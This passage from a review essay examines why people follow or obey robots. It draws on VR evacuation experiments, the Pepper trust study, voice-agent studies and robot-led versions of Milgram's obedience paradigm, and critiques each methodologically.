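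The results tend to support affiliation as the explanation. Participants who liked the robot were more likely to follow it into danger, and Podmoskovye Segodnya reports that following had more to do with liking than with judgments of the robot's intelligence. The humanoid's higher rate also suggests affiliation.

The interpretation of this correlation depends on when participants rated the robot. Skitka's students rated the automated aid only after their flights, but participants in the 2023 version of the virtual experiment rated the robot before the shooting started. They rated how likable, intelligent and alive it seemed on seven-point scales, once in the first building and again after the tour with the errors. If the final experiment kept that order, people can't have reported liking the robot merely to justify having followed it.

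Liking the robot still may not be what led people to follow it. If the humanoid is both more likable and easier to follow, perhaps because its gestures are clearer, liking and following would be correlated across the whole sample even if neither affected the other. The correlation would be stronger evidence if it held among people who all had the same robot. It might also arise because easygoing people give high ratings and go along with requests, whoever makes them.

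Intelligence ratings may also have been weak predictors simply because everyone had just watched the robot get lost twice. If most people therefore gave it similar, middling ratings, those ratings could hardly predict who would follow it. Authority from expertise also requires a belief that the robot has relevant information, which is not quite the same as believing it is intelligent. A person can think a robot is unintelligent and still assume it has a floor plan or a link to the fire alarm. Many of the 2016 participants said they thought the robot knew something they didn't. A better question for the ratings tablet would have been whether the robot knew where the danger was.

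Other studies don't agree on whether people defer more to machines they like. Sidney Scott-Sharoni's doctoral research at Georgia Tech, summarized in Rambler's *Неожиданный эффект*, found across four experiments that people liked human-like AI agents more but were more likely to comply with machine-like ones. In one experiment, participants answered questions, saw an AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. They changed it less often the more human the agent seemed. The human-like agent was also less effective in the last experiment, which used a simulated self-driving car. Safety was at stake there, so the result counts against the idea that affiliation matters only when people are frightened. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that deference depended on how intelligent people judged the robot to be, and DT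 Next's *New brain study* describes a humanoid whose expressive manner made its errors more damaging to trust.

Affiliation also does not easily explain the results for the less human-like robot. Nearly half of the people with that robot followed it into danger, compared with nobody in the switched-off condition. Most of the effect therefore appeared without a humanoid body, and the humanoid added perhaps 20 percentage points. Either people readily see a plainly mechanical robot as a companion, or something else accounts for much of the following. The first is possible. *How I AI*, a UC Merced profile of Holbrook's laboratory, reports that participants often see even these machines as social partners.

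The laboratory is still interested in authority. In the same profile, Holbrook says the group wants to understand when people feel they are no longer responsible because the robot is "in charge." *The Development of Overtrust* suggests a related explanation for the 2016 fire, that people under threat shift responsibility for the decision to the robot. This is close to authority from position, and it could work alongside affiliation, since a frightened person might cling to a companion and also be glad to let it decide.

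Narrowed attention is a separate part of the explanation and may not require affiliation. Someone who stares at a moving robot may never notice the exit they are passing, which would be the weak form of automation bias. The strong form is seeing the exit and following the robot anyway. Stress alone doesn't seem to keep people from noticing the exits, since everyone in the switched-off condition found safety, but stress combined with a gesturing robot might. Holbrook and colleagues planned to use the headset's eye tracking to examine whether how long people looked at the exit signs or the robot predicted following. Those recordings could distinguish the two forms better than a questionnaire could.

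Holbrook concludes in the UC Merced profile that designers should avoid making robots too human-like in some contexts. That advice is clearly sound for this building, because people without directions always found safety and the robot could only make things worse. It is less clearly sound for a crowded nightclub where everyone heads for the familiar front door. If a robot there knew of a better exit, the extra 20 people in 100 who follow a humanoid would also be saved. The experiment tested the humanoid only with bad directions, so it doesn't show whether human-like features would help as much with good ones.

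### How far a headset can stand in for a fire

Researchers use virtual reality for this work because they can't shoot at participants, and even a convincing fake fire is hard to stage safely and get past an ethics board. Earlier evidence gave them reason to worry about relying on simulations. A robot's poor guidance had deterred most people from following it in the Georgia Tech team's on-screen office, but it deterred nobody in the real hallway.

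*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes how researchers used virtual reality headsets to recreate a robot-guided evacuation that had already run in a physical building. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plans in advance. In both versions, participants followed a robot to a location and began reading an article. A fire alarm then went off, and the robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit although closer, familiar ones were available. The two versions' results matched closely on exit choice, evacuation time and trust in the robot. Models of evacuee movement built from the virtual data predicted people's paths in the real building with a mean error of 0.42 centimeters.

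This is the best evidence that a virtual robot can stand in for a real one. It suggests that the gap between the on-screen and hallway results came more from those particular screen experiments than from simulation in general. However, the event was much milder than the one in the Merced study. There was an alarm, but nobody saw flames, and following the robot meant a longer walk to a working exit.

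Matching on exit choice may also have been an easy test. The set-up closely resembles the physical study in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation*, where 95% of people followed the robot. If that was the original study, almost any virtual version where people do as the robot asks would have produced a similar result. A harder test would use a situation where about half of people refuse, as they did with the less human-like robot at Merced, and check whether the same share refuses in a physical building.

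Research without robots offers moderate evidence that people behave in virtual evacuations as they would in real ones. *Use of immersive virtual reality-based experiments to study tactical decision-making* (2023) cites several studies in which people responded to virtual settings much as they do to real ones, including with emotions that suited the situation. In *Crowd Behaviour during High-Stress Evacuations in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2016), pairs of people passing each other in a narrow virtual corridor took paths of the same shape as in real life and chose the same sides, but crowds seemed to flow out more slowly than in most real data sets. Small-scale movement seems to carry over well, but the corridor test didn't depend on people believing their lives were at risk.

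Affiliation depends on how people think of the robot, and that may change with the setting. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people guard computer servers on a university campus with the help of patrolling robots, half in the real buildings and half in a matching virtual world on a screen. Workload differed significantly between the two groups. Based on interviews and running commentary, the groups also differed in their strategies, their mental models of the robots and the type of trust they had in them. The study was small and involved neither a headset nor an emergency. But if people think of a virtual robot differently from a real one, virtual reality may strengthen or weaken the effect that Holbrook and Marghetis's group regards as the explanation.

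The lack of real danger could distort the results in either direction. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people rely on a faulty robot more when they feel threatened, in which case the rate of following would be higher than 59% in a real fire. On the other hand, a virtual fire can't hurt anyone, so a student who feels even slightly obliged to follow the guide can do so without risk, and a student with no guide can run for the exit just as freely. The experiment found both behaviors, and neither requires much fear. The consent procedure in the 2023 version may have lowered the tension further, since the research assistants mentioned that the simulation could include life-threatening emergencies.

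Holbrook and colleagues have been working on a way to make simulated injuries hurt, and their 2023 paper describes a full-body suit that does this with 90 channels of electrical stimulation. If people still follow the robot toward the shooter when they expect pain, politeness toward a guide is a much less likely explanation. If most of them turn back, then the 59% reflects how little participants risked by going along.

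## The expressive Pepper experiment and the effect of human-like cues

In the Merced experiment, a humanoid that had already lost its way twice still led 69% of people toward danger, compared with 46–49% for a less human-like robot. This suggests that human-like cues may make people more forgiving of a robot's errors. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, however, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) conclude that an expressive manner can make those errors more damaging to trust. In their experiment, people made decisions with a humanoid that began to interrupt them and talk nonsense.

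### Fifty men and two versions of Pepper

Pepper is a commercial humanoid robot built for conversation. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with it in a laboratory at Drexel University. Half met an expressive Pepper, which made eye contact, gestured, nodded and occasionally said "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a Pepper that stayed motionless. A hidden operator ran both versions from a script. Drexel's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that both versions said exactly the same things, though the "uh-huhs" must have been an exception.

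Each man went through three rounds, each starting with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel, food or superpowers. Then he imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for a different one. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique, and could then change his ranking. In the first two rounds, Pepper stayed on topic and gave sensible reasons. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically, interrupted, and asked the man to repeat himself.

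The researchers filmed the sessions to see how often people changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They also asked about trust after each round and took three saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. A sensor on the forehead tracked oxygen levels in the front of the brain, which rise and fall with activity there.

### How much the errors cost

Pepper's influence score fell from 0.25 in the good rounds to 0.10 in the bad one, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Self-reported trust also dropped sharply for both versions of Pepper, so the gestures and eye contact did not prevent the loss of trust. Even the score of 0.25 indicates that a friendly and faultless Pepper had modest influence over people who had already made up their minds about a painting or a survival kit.

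It is less clear that the expressive Pepper lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive version. The researchers' own essay for general readers, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), does not support this. The researchers write that errors damaged trust in the robot and its influence whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors.

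The two versions did differ in how closely trust and behavior were related. Trust predicted how far men followed the robot's suggestions among those who met the expressive Pepper, but not among those who met the motionless one. Krueger's claim that a charming robot "pays a steeper price than a plain one" goes further than this pattern allows. Errors could reduce influence from 0.25 to 0.10 in both groups, even if the people who lost the most trust accounted for most of the fall in one group and the fall was unrelated to trust in the other.

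Groups of 25 are also small for comparing correlations. As a rough guide, a correlation among 25 people has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so 0.45 in one group would pass and 0.30 in the other would fail, although a gap that size easily arises by chance. The usual test for a difference between two such correlations is

*z* = (atanh *r*₁ − atanh *r*₂) / √(1/22 + 1/22),

and *z* has to exceed 1.96. If the correlation with the motionless robot were exactly zero, the one with the expressive robot would have to be at least 0.53.

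A more basic problem with treating the fall in influence as lost trust is that Pepper's arguments got worse in the third round. A participant who ignored an illogical case for taking the wrong item to a desert island may have been judging only the argument. To find out whether he had stopped trusting Pepper, the researchers would need a further round in which it gave good reasons again. The evacuation experiments came closer to this, since the robot got lost first and gave its important direction afterwards.

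The bad round also came last in a long session, when people may have been tired of Pepper anyway. Topoglu and colleagues checked this with validation analyses that varied the order. The results gave weak support in the same direction.

### Rude or broken

When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in participants' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people notice uncertainty and broken norms, and in their medial prefrontal cortex, which helps them work out what others intend. The motionless Pepper's errors did not produce this pattern. Topoglu and colleagues infer that people took the expressive robot's mistakes as something like bad manners but saw the motionless robot's as malfunctions.

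Oxytocin rose during the errors with both versions of the robot, even as trust fell. With the expressive Pepper, men with higher oxytocin trusted the robot less. In exploratory analyses, closer coordination between the two brain regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. The researchers suggest that oxytocin acted as a signal to be on guard.

Brain activity is an unreliable guide to what people were thinking. In another experiment from the doctoral dissertation *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) had people do mental tasks together with a robot. Their prefrontal activity was higher when the robot performed well. Harder physical tasks also raised it. Prefrontal activity may therefore reflect effort, and it presumably takes more effort to follow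 a robot that has stopped making sense when it is expressive than when it is not.

Stress could explain much of the oxytocin result. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* found that people's oxytocin fell after they spent time with PARO, a robot seal that people stroke, and that those with the lowest levels were the most willing to meet it again. The paper's explanation is that even the mild stress of an unfamiliar laboratory raises oxytocin, and that the seal put people at ease. A robot that keeps interrupting would instead make people more stressed. This fits the idea of a warning signal fairly well, but people can find a robot stressful without feeling that it has wronged them.

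Pepper's errors were also rude by design. Interrupting is rude whoever does it, and the experiment included no purely technical fault, such as a misread number or a wrong turn. It therefore shows at most that people recognize rudeness more readily when it comes from something that nods and looks at them, not that human-like cues turn technical faults into social offences. The Merced humanoid took wrong turns and admitted them, which was incompetent but polite. This may be why people didn't hold its errors against it.

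All the participants were young men from a Western population, and they met only one model of robot. The operator could presumably see which version was running and might have unintentionally timed the interruptions a little differently between versions.

### An agent that people like but don't follow

Scott-Sharoni's research at Georgia Tech found a different drawback of human-like design that did not depend on people seeing a machine fail. *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents* (2025) compared a human-like AI voice agent with a robotic-sounding one in four experiments.

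In the first experiment, the trivia quiz, the more human-like people found the agent, the more they liked it but the less they changed their answers. In the second, participants made moral judgments, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. They again liked the human-like agent better but went along with the robotic one more.

The third experiment was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. People playing with the human-like agent cooperated less as the game went on and retaliated against it even when this lowered their own score. Cooperation with the robotic agent stayed steady. People's willingness to lose points to punish an agent is better evidence for the social-offence idea than anything in the Pepper data. It isn't evidence about deference, though, since the agent wasn't giving advice.

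The fourth experiment put people in a simulated automated car, and its result is less clear than the headlines imply. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* groups it with the others as a case where the human-like agent had less influence, but also says that people did not consistently obey either agent. Scott-Sharoni's abstract reports that compliance varied with the agent, the car's driving style and the driving scenario. The car experiment is therefore weak evidence against the affiliation explanation of the virtual fire, and weak support for the release's advice that a robotic agent is better than a relatable one when safety is the goal.

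The release attributes the gap between liking the robot and following it to a tendency to see machines as more objective than people, which it calls automation bias. Strictly, that tendency is a belief about machines that may cause automation bias. On this view, a flat, mechanical voice is more persuasive because it suggests that the answer was calculated, without feelings or opinions, while a warm voice makes the same answer sound like a person's guess. This fits well with the money game, in which advice from an "AI" swayed people and advice from an "expert" did not.

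Politeness may also explain part of the gap. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a study at University College London with BERT2, a humanoid assistant. People found an expressive, communicative robot more satisfying to work with despite its mistakes, but some may have lied to the robot to avoid hurting its feelings. If people are that considerate toward a human-like machine, they may also rate it generously. Their ratings would then overstate how much they like it, and it would be less puzzling that they ignore its advice.

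Other voice studies don't fully agree with Scott-Sharoni's. Donna Schreuter and colleagues also tried to sway people's answers in a general-knowledge quiz, using an assistant that communicated by text, a robotic voice or a human-like voice. People conformed significantly more to the human-like voice than to text. This counts against the objectivity explanation if text is the most machine-like of the three, but a voice may also just be harder to ignore than text. In *Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023), twenty teams of at least three people solved a problem with a voice-only agent. The teams' trust and performance changed with how helpful the agent was, but not with how human it sounded.

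### A car named Iris

The best-known evidence that human-like cues raise trust in a machine comes from a driving simulator. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) assigned 100 people to one of three cars: an ordinary car, a car that could steer and control its own speed, or a car that drove in the same way but also had a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. Participants rated the car after a six-minute drive. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that the researchers had designed to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault.

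People with Iris stayed calmer. Waytz and colleagues combined the rise in heart rate after the crash with ratings of how startled each person looked on video, and called the result behavioral trust. It was 0.68 standard deviations higher with Iris than with the nameless automated car, a fairly large difference. People also blamed Iris less for the crash.

On the questionnaire, however, people did not report significantly more trust in Iris than in the nameless car (*p* = 0.14), nor did they like it significantly more. The paper's main result, that human-like features increased trust, comes from averaging the questionnaire with the two measures taken at the crash. So the mismatch in the simulator was the opposite of Scott-Sharoni's, since people's reactions clearly changed but their questionnaire answers did not.

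Staying calm in a crash also differs from deferring to a car. Nobody in the simulator had to choose between Iris's judgment and their own, and Iris never made a mistake. A person might be relaxed because the voice was pleasant. The paper attributes the effect to Iris seeming to have a mind, but it tested this with questions about how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Those are close to questions about competence, so the answers would be expected to correlate with trust.

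The experimenter read nearly the same script to people in the nameless car, so they also heard a human voice, but the words did not seem to come from the car.

### What the pooled studies measure

Meta-analyses generally support human-like design. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found a medium-sized benefit overall. But most of those studies measured how people perceived a robot, and the benefit did not extend to perceived safety, empathy or task performance.

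An average of this kind can hide a harmful effect on behavior. Suppose that human-like cues raise liking by 0.6 standard deviations and lower the following of advice by 0.2, and that researchers measure liking three times as often. The pooled effect is

(3 × 0.6 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.4,

which looks like good news for human-like design, although people follow the robot less.

Newer and larger reviews have not removed this difficulty. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and listed human-likeness among the features that significantly influence whether people accept AI, along with its capability, role and scope of expertise. But accepting a system is different from obeying it when the exit sign points the other way. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* also relies on questionnaire ratings, pooling 131 evaluations of robots to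 test whether people warm to human-like machines only up to a point and then recoil.

### Goodwill, offence and objectivity

These experiments leave three explanations in play. Human-like cues may create goodwill that outlasts a mistake. They may lead people to hold a machine to social standards, so that its mistakes offend. Or a machine-like manner may suggest objectivity, which human-like cues then spoil. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in whose advice people follow:

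| Explanation | Before any error | After a polite mistake | After rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | People follow the human-like agent more | The human-like agent loses less influence | The human-like agent loses less influence |
| Social offence | Little difference, or a human-like advantage | The human-like agent loses more, if people take even technical faults personally | The human-like agent loses much more |
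| Objectivity | People follow the machine-like agent more | The machine-like agent loses more, because a wrong answer undermines its main appeal | Little difference |

Scott-Sharoni's moral-judgment experiment best fits the objectivity explanation. The human-like agent had less influence whether its advice was moral or immoral. If people had been reacting to an offence, the immoral advice should have widened the gap. The Merced fire and shooting results fit the goodwill explanation, as do the BERT2 results, though Holbrook's experiments on lethal decisions found only a small effect of appearance. The Pepper experiment is the only one here that tested rudeness. It counts against the goodwill explanation because being expressive did not protect the robot's influence when it was rude. It would have fully supported the offence explanation only if the expressive Pepper had clearly lost more influence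 than the motionless one.

Each explanation could be right in a different setting. Someone answering a trivia question wants a correct answer, and a machine-like voice may make an answer seem correct, while someone in a burning building may want company. In both the Pepper and voice-agent studies, competence mattered more than manner. Errors cut Pepper's influence by more than half in a single round, and helpfulness changed trust in the twenty teams, while a human voice did not.

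Apologies also test the offence explanation, because an apology can remedy an offence but can't fix a fault. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched and counted bricks. When it failed, it displayed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in their answers to questions about how the robot communicated, and their belief in its competence recovered only partly. The robot always showed the face with the apology, so the face may have added nothing. In the Georgia Tech team's online evacuations, a well-timed apology in a speech bubble had been enough to repair trust.

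## Robots as experimenters in obedience studies

A person can turn down a robot's advice about a painting or a trivia question without defying anyone, but refusing an order is harder. Several researchers have tested whether a robot's orders are also hard to refuse by putting a robot in the experimenter's place in versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments.

### What raised obedience in Milgram's laboratory

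Milgram ran his experiments in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. A volunteer, the "teacher," tested another man, the "learner," on pairs of words and pressed a switch to give him an electric shock for each mistake. The 30 switches went up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but nobody told the volunteer. When volunteers hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set prompts, first asking them politely to continue and finally telling them they had no choice. In the standard version, the learner cried out from the next room, and 25 of 40 volunteers still went on to the last switch.

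Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going up to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) obeyed. The strongest influence was whether the experimenter told people to raise the shocks. When he did, 49% obeyed, compared with 12% when he let participants choose the level. Obedience was also low when two experimenters contradicted each other (4 of 20) and when fellow teachers refused to go on (4 of 40). It also fell when the experimenter left the room. In one version he left recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 people obeyed them.

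The pooled data don't support textbooks' emphasis on the experimenter's legitimacy as an authority. In two versions of the study, an accomplice posing as a fellow participant took over when the experimenter was called away. Eleven of 20 people obeyed when the experimenter had put the accomplice in charge of the shock levels, compared with 4 of 20 when the accomplice only suggested levels. Haslam and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the lack of explicit directions rather than the accomplice's lack of rank. After they adjusted for the other factors, obedience was somewhat higher under a peer than under a scientist, though they warn that this result may be unreliable.

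I doubt these two versions can settle the matter, since rank and directness changed together. The accomplice who got 55% also borrowed authority from the scientist who had appointed him. A robot that a university puts in charge of an experiment is in much the same position.

The prestige of the setting made no measurable difference either. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people obeyed, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching Yale version. Milgram also ran the Yale version with different actors, and 20 of 40 obeyed. With groups this small, a difference of 15 percentage points may mean very little, and most of the robot studies had smaller groups.

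### Renaming files for a robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Participants changed the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png, supposedly to produce examples for a machine-learning system. The batches kept growing, for example from 500 files to 1,000 and then 5,000.

The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), written by two of the researchers, describes how the team pressed participants to continue. The researchers told participants three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they felt they had given enough data. For half of the participants, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the others, it was Nao, a 58-centimeter-tall humanoid robot with a childlike voice, controlled by a hidden operator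 in the next room. Anyone who tried to quit heard "Please continue. We need more data." Those who insisted heard three more prompts, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The prompts restarted the next time the person tried to quit, and sessions lasted at most 80 minutes.

According to Fast Company's *Study Says Robots Can Pressure Humans To Do Things Against Their Will*, 12 of the 14 people with the human experimenter kept going for the full 80 minutes, as did 6 of the 13 with the robot. Later papers quote these results as 86% and 46%. The difference is only just statistically significant, with *p* at about 0.046 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. If one more person had obeyed the robot, *p* would have been about 0.10.

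Participants argued with the robot, offered it compromises and tried to reason with it. Some said afterwards that they had carried on even though they thought it might be broken. The robot's perceived expertise can't easily explain their obedience. A person who thinks a robot is malfunctioning doesn't believe it knows best, and people don't need special knowledge to see that renaming files is dull.

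Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended the experiment to robots with other bodies. 38% of people obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50% obeyed one that looked like a computer server, so a face and arms gave Nao no evident advantage. They found that the robot's body had no effect on obedience and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the obedience to the server-like robot counts against the view that people obey robots because of human-like cues.

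The human experimenter's advantage was smaller in Poland. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the file-renaming task at SWPS University with Pepper, the humanoid from the Drexel trust experiment. Pepper was obeyed by 63% of people, and a human experimenter by 75%. This 12-point gap is modest, and each group would need roughly 110 people for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. The Polish rates may also reflect something milder than the Canadian ones. A pause of more than ten seconds was enough to trigger a prompt, so some people who "obeyed" may have paused because their attention drifted rather than because they were trying to leave.

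The pace and amount of work differed more. SWPS University reports that people took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot Pepper and 23 seconds under a person, and changed an average of 224 files under Pepper and 355 under a person. The times probably exaggerate the gap. Someone who changed 224 files at 82 seconds each would have worked for more than five hours, so a few people who nearly stopped working must have raised the average. The file counts are a better guide, and they were 37% lower under the robot.

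The robot was therefore better at getting people to stay than at getting them to work. Milgram's participants may not have been diligent either. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings, which checked whether obedient participants followed the instructions for the memory test. Counting how many people stay to the end misses this kind of quiet resistance.

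### A robot that orders electric shocks

Renaming files harms no one, so the task lacks the moral conflict of Milgram's experiments. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) restored that conflict in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, using a shortened procedure that ethics boards accept, with ten switches and a top shock of 150 volts. Twenty people took orders from a professor and 20 from a humanoid robot. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten switches, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

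The identical obedience rates are weak evidence that the robot and the professor had equal authority, because the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference. With 20 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 20 percentage points in either direction. Both rates were also close to 100%, so there was little room for the professor to get more obedience than the robot.

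A later study from the same university shows that people need little urging to complete the short procedure. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran it with a human professor, and 36 of 40 people in the standard condition pressed every switch. The median number of prompts they needed was zero, so at least half of them went to the end without prompting. If the 2023 participants were similar, many of their sessions did not test whether the robot could overcome reluctance. The Manitoba task was a much better test of this because it made nearly everyone want to stop.

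Participants may also have doubted that the shocks were real. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) reports on recordings of 91 conversations held right after Milgram's sessions, in which most of the obedient participants justified continuing by saying they believed the learner was not being harmed. But researchers writing in Scientific American reanalyzed Milgram's data and found that participants, when asked, overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks. Participants gave both kinds of answer after the fact, so some may have claimed disbelief to excuse shocking a stranger, while others may have claimed belief to avoid calling the professor's experiment unconvincing.

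Doubt about whether participants believed the shocks were real is probably more serious when a robot is in charge. It is hard to believe that a modern university would let a professor hurt a stranger, and perhaps harder to believe that it would let a robot do so. If neither group believed in the shocks, equal obedience to the professor and the robot would show only that people will press buttons they think are harmless, whoever gives the order.

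### Handing over the blame

Milgram explained obedience by arguing that people can enter an "agentic state," in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. The equivalent idea for robots is responsibility shift, which *The Development of Overtrust* offered as a possible reason for following a robot in a fire.

Milgram asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Fully obedient participants gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, although Milgram's theory seems to predict much more. Grzyb and Dolinski defend the theory by arguing that people may blame themselves in hindsight for something that did not feel like their own act at the time. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test with a questionnaire.

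The other objection is that participants usually complied with the first three prompts, which were more like requests, but always refused after the fourth, the only clear command. People who had become instruments of someone else's will should have obeyed it. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from a superior is often an order in disguise, and that the fourth prompt broke the promise, made at the start, that participants could withdraw. I find this reply more convincing. It also applies to the Manitoba study, where people reminded the robot of the same promise and then often went back to work.

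Better evidence comes from measurements taken during the act. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has had volunteers press a key that cost a partner money or gave them a real, painful shock, either freely or on an experimenter's orders. Under orders, people perceived a longer delay between the key press and its result, which researchers treat as a sign that an action feels less like one's own. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review of Caspar's book, adds that brain recordings differ between ordered and freely chosen shocks. However, feeling that an act is less one's own isn't quite the same as thinking someone else is to blame for it, and the orders in these experiments came from a person rather than a robot.

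Nobody can punish a robot or make it feel guilty, so it should be hard to blame. If obedience depended on handing responsibility to whoever gives the orders, people should have obeyed the professor more readily than the robot in the shock experiment. Obedience may have been too close to the maximum for that difference to show, or participants may have passed the responsibility to the researchers behind the robot. Responsibility shift can't explain much of the obedience in the file-renaming experiments, where there was no victim and almost nothing to be blamed for.

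Another explanation is that people obey to avoid a confrontation. Milgram noticed that volunteers dreaded seeming rude if they broke off to the experimenter's face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of different versions of the experiment, in which an average of about 55% of people went to the end when stopping meant a direct clash, compared with about 11% when it didn't. The Manitoba results fit this explanation fairly well. People argued with Nao as if it were a person, which suggests that defying it was somewhat uncomfortable, but fewer gave in to it than to a man in a lab coat.

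Experiments at the Technical University of Darmstadt point to another reason people comply with robots. *See No Evil, Hear No Evil* (Stock-Homburg and Nguyen, 2023) reports two experiments with social robots in a corporate setting, with 210 and 438 participants. Nguyen's 2025 dissertation, *When Robots Err*, draws on the idea that people spread responsibility when others are present, but it explains compliance mainly by how people judge their own ability. People implicitly compared themselves with a faulty robot, judged themselves less capable, and therefore did what it recommended.

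People who defer to a robot because it seems more capable (authority from expertise) should stop once they are sure it is wrong, whereas people who defer to avoid blame (responsibility shift) have a reason to follow it even then. The Darmstadt participants seem to belong to the first group, and the Manitoba participants who suspected a malfunction clearly don't.

One Darmstadt result is puzzling on either account. Automation bias was weaker when the robot was more reliable, although a reliable robot should make people feel more inferior. This may be because following a reliable robot is less often a mistake, which leaves less bias to find. Unlike most of this research, Nguyen's later experiments compared robots with people. Participants accepted false news more carelessly from a robot than from a human, and were worse at recognizing it. Robots can evidently have more influence than people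 when they supply information, but less when they supervise tedious work.

### The robot or the university

All of the obedience experiments took place under the authority of a university, so people may have been obeying the institution rather than the robot, as they may have been in the staged fire at Georgia Tech.

The Manitoba script makes this plausible. The robot told people that "we" needed more data and that the experiment required them to continue, so it was speaking for the researchers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*, the researchers also told participants they were helping the engineering department test the robot's intelligence. A cooperative person might have stayed just to help the engineers with their test. Cormier and colleagues themselves raised the possibility of a "deflection of the authority role from the robot to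 a person."

Still, the university can't be the whole explanation. It stood behind both the human experimenter and the robot, yet obedience was 86% with the human and 46% with the robot. In the Polish study, people also worked faster for a person than for Pepper. Who gives the orders must therefore affect how people respond. But neither study had a group with no supervisor, so these comparisons can't show whether the robot added anything. Some people might have renamed files for 80 minutes with only written instructions. When Milgram used recorded instructions, 15 of 40 people followed them to the end, so an absent authority can get a good deal of obedience without any robot.

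Geiskkovitch and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether people obey only humans. They compared robots that seemed autonomous with one that participants understood to be remotely controlled. If people obey only humans, the remotely controlled robot should have gotten more obedience, but the researchers found no such effect. However, participants might have seen all the robots as messengers for the university, in which case it wouldn't matter who controlled them.

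The institution's influence on obedience probably doesn't depend on its prestige. Moving the experiment from Yale to Bridgeport made no clear difference to Milgram's results, and Grzyb and Dolinski cite research in which obedience stayed just as high when the experimenters presented the study as a commercial marketing test. In every version, some kind of organization had still recruited the participants, paid them and appointed someone to give directions.

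An experiment would have to vary the robot and its sponsor independently to separate their effects. Participants could hear the same prompts from a person, a robot or a loudspeaker, while another group heard none. If the loudspeaker produced as much obedience as the robot, the robot's body and apparent intelligence would not be increasing it. The wording should vary too, because "I want you to continue" presents the demand as the robot's own, unlike "the experiment requires that you continue".

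In the most revealing condition, the experimenter would telephone halfway through to say that the participant was free to go, while the robot kept demanding more files. When one of Milgram's two experimenters called for a stop, only 4 of 20 people went on to 450 volts. If the robot's authority comes entirely from the experimenter, almost everyone should leave after the call. People who stayed would be obeying the robot, or at least finding it awkward to walk out on. Before participants decide whether to stay, researchers could also ask them who is responsible, which would avoid the hindsight problem in Milgram's own figures.

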